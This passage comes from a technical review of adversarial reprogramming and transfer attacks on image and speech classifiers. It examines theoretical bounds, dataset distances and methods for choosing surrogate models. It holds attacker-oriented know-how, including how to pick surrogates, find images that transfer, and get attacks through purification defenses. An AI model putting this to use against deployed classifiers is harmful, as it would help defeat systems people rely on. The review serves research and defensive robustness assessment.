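High accuracy on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a program reuses what the model learned. Training can even make a model harder to reprogram. Englert and Lazić prove that after unlimited training on one kind of easily separated dataset, no program does much better than guessing on certain new tasks.

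### The first-order model and its two terms

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, approximate the average loss on $n$ target images as

$$L(\delta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i+\delta\cdot g,\qquad g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i$$

where $\delta$ is the program, $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$ without it, and $g_i$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the frame pixels. The first term is small if the model's existing answers already fit the new labels. The second is what the program can gain. With every pixel limited to the range from −1 to 1, the best choice is $\delta=-\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which lowers the loss by $\|g\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $g$. This gain is larger for a bigger frame and when different images have similar gradients. The measure of similarity is

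$$r=\frac{\|g\|_1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\|g_i\|_1}$$

Zheng and colleagues call $r$ gradient alignment, but it compares the gradients of different images on one model, not those of two models on one image. It equals 1 if no pixel has a positive gradient for one image and a negative gradient for another. They write that perpendicular gradients are enough to make $r=1$, which is not quite right, because $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular and give $r=0.5$.

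They tested 14 combinations of model, source dataset and target dataset. The models were AlexNet, EfficientNet and CWNet, a small network for recognizing digits. The datasets were ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST and the ten Chinese digits from HCL2000, a handwriting collection. Each program learned from 5,000 labeled images. These are the results for AlexNet:

| Source data | Target data | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | $r$ before | $r$ after |
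|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 2.5 | 97.2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet | MNIST | 11.6 | 90.1 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 9.3 | 46.0 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | 12.8 | 49.1 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | 9.9 | 21.8 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| None (random weights) | MNIST | 11.8 | 20.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| None (random weights) | Chinese digits | 9.0 | 28.7 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

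Accuracy before reprogramming, the study's measure of source-target domain alignment, had little relation to accuracy afterward. But it is a poor measure of how similar two datasets are, because with an arbitrary label map even closely related datasets should start near 10%. All 14 tasks started between 2.5% and 14.3%, so there was little variation in initial accuracy that could correlate with final accuracy.

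Across the tasks, final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with $r$ measured after reprogramming, but no significant correlation with $r$ measured beforehand. Englert and Lazić object that the first correlation is unsurprising and that how to use it for prediction is unclear.

High accuracy may itself raise $r$. Once the model classifies most images confidently and correctly, their gradients nearly vanish, and $r$ depends on the few images it still gets wrong. Unrelated random gradients from $k$ images give an $r$ of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. At 97.2% accuracy, the model misclassifies 28 of the 1,000 test images, so even unrelated gradients would give an $r$ of about 0.19, the value measured for the Chinese digits.

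The transfer from Chinese digits to MNIST shows a limit of the first-order model. The initial $r$ was 0.92, yet the program reached only 21.8%. Before reprogramming, models tended to put all the target images into one or a few classes. Gradients can then align because they all make those classes less likely, which lowers the loss without distinguishing the digits. A linear model has the same limitation.

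### Where reprogramming failed

Zheng and colleagues list three situations in which reprogramming works badly. The first is a difficult target task, such as CIFAR-10. The second is a small model. CWNet, for example, reached 45.3% when reprogrammed from MNIST to Chinese digits and 19.1% in the other direction. The third is a large model trained on a small, simple dataset, such as AlexNet trained on digits. They suggest that such a model still computes a simple function, which gives a program little to exploit.

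Photograph classifiers could be reprogrammed to read digits far better than digit classifiers could, so similarity between the tasks did not help. But the experiment may have put the digit classifiers at a disadvantage. It padded small images with zeros to 224 by 224 pixels, apparently during training as well. If so, the digit classifiers were trained only on images with a blank border where the program goes, while the ImageNet models were trained on photographs that fill the whole image. Training the digit classifiers on digits enlarged to fill the image would test this explanation.

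The size of the frame mattered less. Shrinking the frame from 224 to 64 pixels across lowered the ImageNet AlexNet's accuracy on MNIST from 90.1% to 76.5%.

### A distance measured after reprogramming

*Voice2Series* (Yang, Tsai and Chen, 2021) reprograms speech models to classify time series, such as heart signals and sensor readings. It places the series inside a longer audio input and learns the remaining values. It assigns several spoken words to each target class and scores the class by the model's average confidence in those words.

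They also state a bound on the error after reprogramming:

$$\text{target risk}\le \varepsilon_S+2\sqrt{K}\;W_1\big(z(x_t+\delta^*),\,z(x_s)\big)$$

Risk is the average Euclidean distance between the model's output probabilities and the one-hot vector for the correct answer. The source risk is $\varepsilon_S$, $K$ is the number of source classes, and $\delta^*$ is the best program. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the model's raw scores $z$ for reprogrammed target data $x_t$ and for source data $x_s$.

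On this account, source and target need to be close, but the bound uses their distance after reprogramming. Zheng and colleagues found that alignment hardly mattered, but they measured it before reprogramming, so the two results need not conflict. Neither quantity is a distance between the original datasets. On a dataset of finger-bone outlines, Yang and colleagues found that the distance and the test loss fell together as the program trained. Data that start far from the source data can therefore end up close to them in the model's outputs.

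The bound is too loose to predict accuracy. With 35 spoken words, $2\sqrt{K}$ is about 11.8. Yang and colleagues estimated the average distance at 1.83, using an approximation that takes less computation. The bound therefore comes to about 22, while the risk can never exceed $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4.

It also does not hold in general, because it does not account for whether the right classes match. Suppose a model distinguishes two words perfectly, and the target data are the same recordings with labels decided by coin toss. The source risk is 0, and with no program the distance is also 0, so the inequality implies a target risk of 0, which is impossible because no model can predict a coin toss. (Every program has the same expected risk here, so leaving the recordings unchanged counts as a best program.) The inequality does hold if one compares each target class with the source class that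 represents it, then averages using the target's class frequencies.

### Programs compared with linear probes

A program usually has more trained parameters than a linear probe. The frame around an MNIST digit in a 299 by 299 color image has about 266,000 values, while a ten-class probe on 2,048 features has 20,490. Tsao, Hsiung and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Visual Prompting Outperform Linear Probing for Vision-Language Models?*, give similar proportions for CLIP on EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, where a prompt has about 150,000 parameters, a probe has 5,000 and full fine-tuning has 151 million. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that programs suit small datasets because they have few parameters, but programs have few parameters only in comparison with fine-tuning.

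Both methods need labeled target data. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022), an ImageNet ResNet-50 reprogrammed to recognize seven types of skin lesion reached 75.3% accuracy with 3,900 training images and 81.6% with 9,200. The experiment had no linear probe for comparison.

Yang and colleagues compared programs of about 16,000 numbers with fine-tuning the same speech model with a new final layer. Across 30 datasets, the programs averaged 89.4% accuracy and fine-tuning averaged 57.6%. But the fine-tuning baseline seems to have failed, since it scored 9.5% on a seven-class dataset, where guessing would give about 14%. A linear probe on the frozen model would have been a fairer comparison.

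On CIFAR-10, linear probes on standard ImageNet models usually reach 80% accuracy or more, compared with 59% to 69% for the programs of Elsayed and colleagues. Image size may explain part of the gap, since researchers normally enlarge the images before applying a probe, while a program leaves them small in the middle of the frame.

Tsao and colleagues report that prompts tend to beat probes on data unlike the model's training data, such as house numbers, and to lose on more familiar images, such as textures. They suggest that a prompt supplies useful features in the first case and interferes with existing ones in the second. Their score for choosing between the methods picked the better one on 7 to 11 of 12 datasets, depending on the model and on how they approximated the prompt. However, the accuracies for prompts and probes came from two different papers. They also assume a linear layer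 on top of the prompted features when computing the score, so it does not isolate the effect of changing the input.

In more recent studies, pixel prompts still perform worse than methods that change the model's weights. In *Visual Prompting Reimagined*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the learned change from the input to an internal layer. In a ResNet-101, using the best layer improved accuracy by about 5 points over a pixel prompt, with 100,000 trained parameters instead of 150,000. Late layers worked best in convolutional networks, and early layers worked best in vision transformers.

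For attacks between separately trained models, by contrast, changing the input worked better than changing the features. Prompts differ because they run on the model they were trained on, so the feature coordinates always match.

Some visual prompts are learned tokens inside a transformer rather than changes to the input image. *Attention to the Burstiness in Visual Prompt Tuning!* (2025) reports that prompts of this kind beat linear probing on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. *Whispering to a Blackbox* (2026) instead changes the pixels, using a learned transformation of the image to help a frozen text-recognition model with its existing task.

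### Consequences for attacks meant to cause errors

Successful reprogramming shows how much control the input gives over a model under conditions that favor the attacker. The attacker has labeled data and either the model's weights or a large number of queries, and can usually set the pixels in the frame to any value. Elsayed and colleagues also got nearly invisible programs to work, but with lower accuracy.

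Training also affects reprogramming differently from small adversarial perturbations. Adversarial training is a common defense against small perturbations, but an adversarially trained Inception-v3 was as easy to reprogram for MNIST as the standard one, with 97.5% accuracy. Networks with random weights can also be reprogrammed, even though they haven't learned any fragile patterns that another model might share. Reprogramming an ImageNet model to classify digits is therefore no evidence that a perturbation computed on that model would fool a separately trained digit classifier.

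The first-order model also applies to universal perturbations. On a single model, a perturbation with budget $\varepsilon$ can raise the average loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, where $g$ is the average gradient over the attacked images, so similar gradients across the images are enough for the attack to work. For the attack to transfer, the surrogate's and the victim's average gradients must also align, which experiments that reprogram one model at a time do not test.

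The 2022 study of medical images comes closer because it moved programs between models. A program learned on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and then refined by querying an ImageNet AlexNet reached 80.3% accuracy on retinal photographs after 26,400 queries, compared with 79.3% after 134,400 queries for a program learned on AlexNet from scratch. The ResNet-50 program was evidently a useful starting point, but the study does not report its accuracy on AlexNet before refinement. Both models were also trained on ImageNet, so transfer between models with different source datasets remains untested.

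## Predicting transfer from dataset distance and model discrepancy

An attacker who gets only one try would like to know in advance whether a perturbation will fool the victim. The attacker could predict this by comparing the two training sets or the two models. Researchers have devised several distances between datasets, but mainly to predict knowledge transfer. Most of the predictors tested for attacks compare models.

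### Three distances between datasets

For two datasets of $n$ points each, the Wasserstein distance, or the least average movement that turns one into the other, is

$$W_1=\min_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-x'_{\sigma(i)}\|$$

where $\sigma$ pairs each point of the first dataset with one point of the second. If a single number describes each image, the best pairing is in sorted order. Suppose three images have a brightness of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and three others have 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The moves are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the distance is 0.2.

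A measure that takes less compute passes both datasets through a pretrained encoder and compares only the average feature vectors. It doesn't measure how the features spread around their average. In the brightness example, both averages are 0.5, so this distance is 0. It also misses any differences that aren't reflected in the encoder's features.

Neither measure uses labels. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, add them through the optimal transport dataset distance, or OTDD. They represent each label $y$ by the distribution $\alpha_y$ of the images that carry it, which makes labels comparable even if the datasets have no class in common. Moving a labeled image $(x,y)$ to $(x',y')$ then costs

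$$\Big(\|x-x'\|^p+W_p^p(\alpha_y,\alpha_{y'})\Big)^{1/p}$$

and the OTDD is the lowest average cost over all pairings.

Suppose two datasets contain the same four images, with brightness 0, 1, 2 and 3. One labels the first two "night" and the last two "day", while the other labels 0 and 2 "indoors" and 1 and 3 "outdoors". The plain Wasserstein distance between the datasets is 0. With $p=1$, pairing each image with itself gives a distance of 0.5 for the first and last images and 1.5 for the middle two. The average is 1, and no other pairing has a lower average, so the OTDD is 1. Renaming the classes wouldn't change the OTDD, which suits untargeted attacks because they don't depend on class names either.

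The worst-case time to compute the exact OTDD grows as $n^5\log n$, so Alvarez-Melis and Fusi treat each class as a Gaussian. This approximation requires only each class's mean and covariance, and it never overestimates the exact distance. *Flowing Datasets with Wasserstein over Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2025) mentions a newer version that projects each labeled example to a single number.

The faint patterns that attacks exploit can have little effect on any of these distances. Suppose the paired images of two datasets typically differ by 0.25 per pixel. For 224 by 224 color images, that is a Euclidean distance of about 97. Adding an unrelated pattern of 4/255 per pixel to every image in one dataset raises the distance by only 0.2%, to about 97.2. But a model may come to depend on the pattern if it reveals the class.

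### Tests against knowledge transfer

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi compared the OTDD with knowledge transfer among five datasets of small grayscale images: MNIST, EMNIST letters, Fashion-MNIST, the Japanese characters of KMNIST, and USPS digits. They trained a small convolutional network on one dataset, then froze its convolutional layers and retrained the top three layers on another. They measured improvement as the relative reduction in error compared with training on the target dataset alone, so a fall from 10% to 8% counts as a 20% improvement. They ran each pair ten times and report a strong, significant correlation between distance and improvement.

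Some of the details make the correlation more persuasive. The dataset closest to MNIST by the OTDD is the EMNIST letters, not the USPS digits, and EMNIST was also the best source for MNIST. Cropping the MNIST images brought them closer to USPS and improved transfer, while most rotations moved them farther away and reduced it. The correlation also held for altered versions of Tiny-ImageNet as sources for CIFAR-10, and for text classification with BERT and 100 examples per target class.

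Five datasets give only ten distances, and each dataset appears in four of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Transfer also often depends on which dataset is the source, which a symmetric distance cannot capture. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) found that CIFAR-100 was a good source for CIFAR-10 but not the reverse. That study used the earth mover's distance ($W_1$) to predict only how much an adversarially trained source model gains over a standard one. The gain tended to be larger for more distant target datasets.

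No published work seems to have tested whether any of these distances predicts attack transfer across many pairs of datasets. The closest is *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020), which uses the victim's accuracy on the surrogate's test set as a sign of shared features. Attacks transferred better when that accuracy was higher. That accuracy measures the victim's behavior more than its data, and it works only if the two models have the same classes.

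Liang and colleagues' graded CIFAR-10 experiment is also relevant, but it covers only five levels of similarity. Patil and colleagues saw a separation between intrusion datasets but compared only two. A proper test would train one architecture from scratch on dozens of datasets, run attacks between every pair, and check whether dataset distance predicts transfer success better than the victim model's fragility under random noise does.

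### Different victims at a distance of zero

Even a perfect measure of dataset distance might be the wrong quantity for predicting transfer, because transfer depends directly on the two models and only indirectly on their training data. Models can learn different things from the same data or similar things from different data.

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, gave the attacker access to everything except the victim's weights. They trained a surrogate and 100 victim models on MNIST with the same architecture and algorithm, changing only the random starting weights. They then made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 test images and recorded the share of victims each version fooled. The standard deviation of that share was 0.18 over all 100,000 versions, but only 0.02 on average among versions of the same image.

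All the models shared a training set, so dataset distance explains none of this variation. Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker cannot practically predict whether a given example will fool a given victim. They describe someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition, for whom even an 80% chance of success is too low.

This is a good argument against certainty but a weaker one against useful forecasts. Almost all the variation was between images, so an attacker could train a few extra models, find the images that transfer most reliably and submit only those. The attack in the experiment also stayed very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where small differences between models matter most.

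Earlier results are consistent with this. Perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 almost never fooled an attack-resistant one trained on the same images. But in the graded experiment, attacks from a model trained without vehicles were nearly as effective against a vehicle classifier as those from a model trained only on vehicles.

### A bound based on the difference between models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, leave the datasets out and bound transfer by a difference between models. They imagine that the attacker draws surrogates from one distribution of models, $S$, and meets a victim from another, $V$. Let $R_S(x')$ and $R_V(x')$ be the average failure of the perturbed image $x'$ on each, from 0 for certain success to 1 for certain failure. The simplest version of the bound is

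$$R_V(x')\le R_S(x')+D,\qquad D=\sup_{z\in\mathcal{X}_r}\big|R_V(z)-R_S(z)\big|$$

where $\mathcal{X}_r$ contains the perturbed images within the budget whose failure on the surrogates is at most $r$. Zheng and colleagues call $D$ the adversarial model discrepancy. If an image fails on 10% of surrogates and $D$ is 0.3, it fails on at most 40% of victims.

The discrepancy counts only disagreement between models on images that fool the surrogates, which makes it more relevant to transfer than a general comparison of the models. But this version is close to a restatement of the definition, since the gap for one image cannot exceed the largest gap over all the candidates.

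The full bound allows for the attacker having only $K$ surrogates. With probability $1-\delta$ over the draw of those surrogates,

$$R_V(x')\le \max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho}\hat R_S(x'+e)+\frac{D_\phi}{c_1}+c_2 r+\varepsilon_K$$

Here $\hat R_S$ is the average over the $K$ surrogates, $D_\phi$ generalizes $D$ to other measures of divergence, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that must satisfy a condition on the surrogates' losses. The first term is low if the attack still works after any small further change $e$, a property called flatness. The last term shrinks as the attacker adds surrogates and grows with the number of input values.

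The proof assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from $S$. It also requires $D_\phi$, which depends on the unknown victims, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker cannot compute it. A large discrepancy doesn't prove that an attack will fail, because the bound only limits how badly the attack can do. The bound also doesn't convert a distance between datasets into a discrepancy between models.

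Zheng and colleagues use the bound to guide their choice of surrogates, reasoning that a varied collection is more likely to cover the victim's weaknesses. Their attack, DRAP, fine-tunes five pretrained ImageNet models for 40 rounds each and keeps a copy after every round, which gives 200 surrogates that are far from independent. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, DRAP succeeded on 46.2% of images on average over 31 ImageNet victims, compared with 45.1% for SIA, the best earlier attack tested. SIA did better against normally trained victims, while DRAP did better against adversarially trained ones. The earlier attacks used only the five original models, so some of DRAP's advantage may come from its extra surrogates.

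Removing one kind of surrogate and attacking victims of that kind tests the discrepancy more directly. The table gives success rates in percent. "Transformers" includes a few related architectures.

| Kind removed from the surrogates and attacked | All surrogates | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained convolutional networks | 80.3 | 47.8 |
| Normally trained transformers | 42.6 | 35.2 |
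| Adversarially trained convolutional networks | 24.9 | 23.7 |
| Adversarially trained transformers | 20.2 | 16.6 |

Attack success fell with every removal, as the theory suggests. The first removal had a larger effect than the others, perhaps partly because it took away two of the five starting models and the others took away only one each. Removing normally trained surrogates had little effect on attacks against adversarially trained victims, and vice versa, so Zheng and colleagues advise attackers with few surrogates to vary the training method before the architecture. In each experiment, the surrogates and the victim were trained on the same dataset.

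### Choosing a surrogate with a few queries

Attackers often have many public models to choose from, and a bad choice can be worse than using no surrogate at all. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, compared 48 ImageNet models on 100 images that all of them classified correctly. They didn't fix a perturbation budget. Instead, they took the direction of the perturbation from the surrogate and measured how far along it they had to go to fool the victim. If $d$ is the distortion that an attack needs, the score is

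$$T=\frac{\sum\big(d_{\text{transfer}}-d_{\text{query}}\big)}{\sum\big(d_{\text{white-box}}-d_{\text{query}}\big)}$$

A score of 1 means the transferred attack does as well as a white-box attack on the victim, and 0 means it does only as well as an attack that makes 2,000 queries without a surrogate. If the white-box attack needs an average distortion of 0.2 and the query attack needs 10, a transferred attack that needs 5 scores 0.51, and one that needs 12 scores −0.20.

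Maho and colleagues rank surrogates by multiplying their similarity to the victim by the quality of the particular perturbation. They estimate similarity by comparing the two models' predicted labels on 200 ordinary photographs. A perturbation's quality is high if it fools the attacker's other models with little distortion. The table shows average scores for three attacks with a single surrogate, and for DI, the best of them, with three surrogates. No surrogate had an architecture like the victim's.

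| How the attacker chooses | DI | TAIG | DWP | DI, three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 | 0.43 |
| Similarity to the victim | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 | 0.59 |
| Quality of the perturbation | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

With one random surrogate, all three attacks did worse than the query attack. Two hundred queries were enough to identify much better surrogates, but attackers could get most of the improvement without those queries. Testing perturbations on the attacker's own models raised DI's score to 0.38, and the queries added only 0.02. These results support the idea that attackers can use spare models to predict which images will transfer. Every transferred attack still needs a few queries to find the right distortion.

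Ranking surrogates by plain success rate on the attacker's other models gave DI a score of −0.21, no better than a random choice. Attacking a resistant surrogate produces large perturbations that fool many models, but a smaller perturbation in a better direction would have been enough to fool them.

All 48 models performed the same task. The method compares two models by estimating the mutual information between their predictions, meaning how much one model's predictions reveal about the other's. In principle, this doesn't require matching labels, so the method could be tried on models with different classes.

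### Maps of sensitive pixels

Gradient alignment is the measure of model similarity most directly tied to attack transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses a simplified version. For each image, Wang and colleagues make a map of the model's gradients. Each color value of each pixel gets +1 if the gradient of the loss is above a small threshold, −1 if it is below the negative of that threshold, and 0 otherwise. The similarity of two models is the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images. For example, the maps (1, 0, −1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1) have a cosine of about 0.82.

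Among four standard and four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, the similarity was near zero for every pair that included a standard model and positive for every pair of adversarially trained models. Transfer at a budget of 4/255 followed a similar pattern after Wang and colleagues divided each success rate by that of a white-box attack on the same victim. For example, attacks crafted on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled an adversarially trained ViT-B on 13.6% of images, about a third of the white-box rate of 42.0%.

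The measure is symmetric, so it cannot explain why attacks from adversarially trained models to standard ones worked better than the reverse. The same Swin-B was a strong surrogate against standard classifiers at 16/255, although its map hardly resembled theirs. As a second criterion, Wang and colleagues suggest choosing a surrogate with few sensitive pixels. Its perturbations then fall on areas that other models are also likely to use, while a surrogate with many sensitive pixels may waste the perturbation budget on areas that the victim model does not use.

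They also made maps for purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier sees it. Many purifiers have no usable gradients, so these maps record how the cleaned image responds to random noise. All pairs of purifiers had positive similarity, and attacks computed through one of them, DDIM, succeeded on an average of about 80% of images across eight others. Against DiffPure, one of the stronger purifiers, attacks succeeded on 63.6% of images with DDIM as the surrogate and 7.4% with a simple averaging filter. However, the surrogate and the victim always used the same classifier, so the attacker had the weights of a large part of the victim.

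### What each predictor requires

| Predictor | What it requires from the victim | Is that realistic for an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance or average features | A sample of its training images | Only if the data are public or easy to guess |
| OTDD | Training images with labels | Less often, since companies rarely share labels |
| Adversarial model discrepancy | How every plausible victim responds to every candidate image | No, though it can guide the choice of surrogates |
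| Similarity of predictions | Predicted labels for about 200 ordinary images | Yes, for any service that answers queries |
| Tests on the attacker's other models | Nothing, if those models resemble the victim | Yes, but the resemblance is a guess |
| Sensitive-pixel maps of classifiers | Its input gradients | No, and with gradients the attacker could attack it directly |
| Sensitive-pixel maps of purifiers | The cleaned images | Rarely, because a service normally returns only its answer |

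The distance between two models' decision boundaries may also predict transfer. Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundaries were closer to each other than to the data along adversarial directions, random directions and directions toward other classes. An attacker can locate the victim's boundary along a given direction by submitting images at different distances, but this takes several queries per image and directly shows whether the attack works, so a prediction adds little.

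A company checking its own model has the weights and the training data, so it can compute nearly everything in the table. It can also measure the risk more directly by running attacks from public models and counting the errors.
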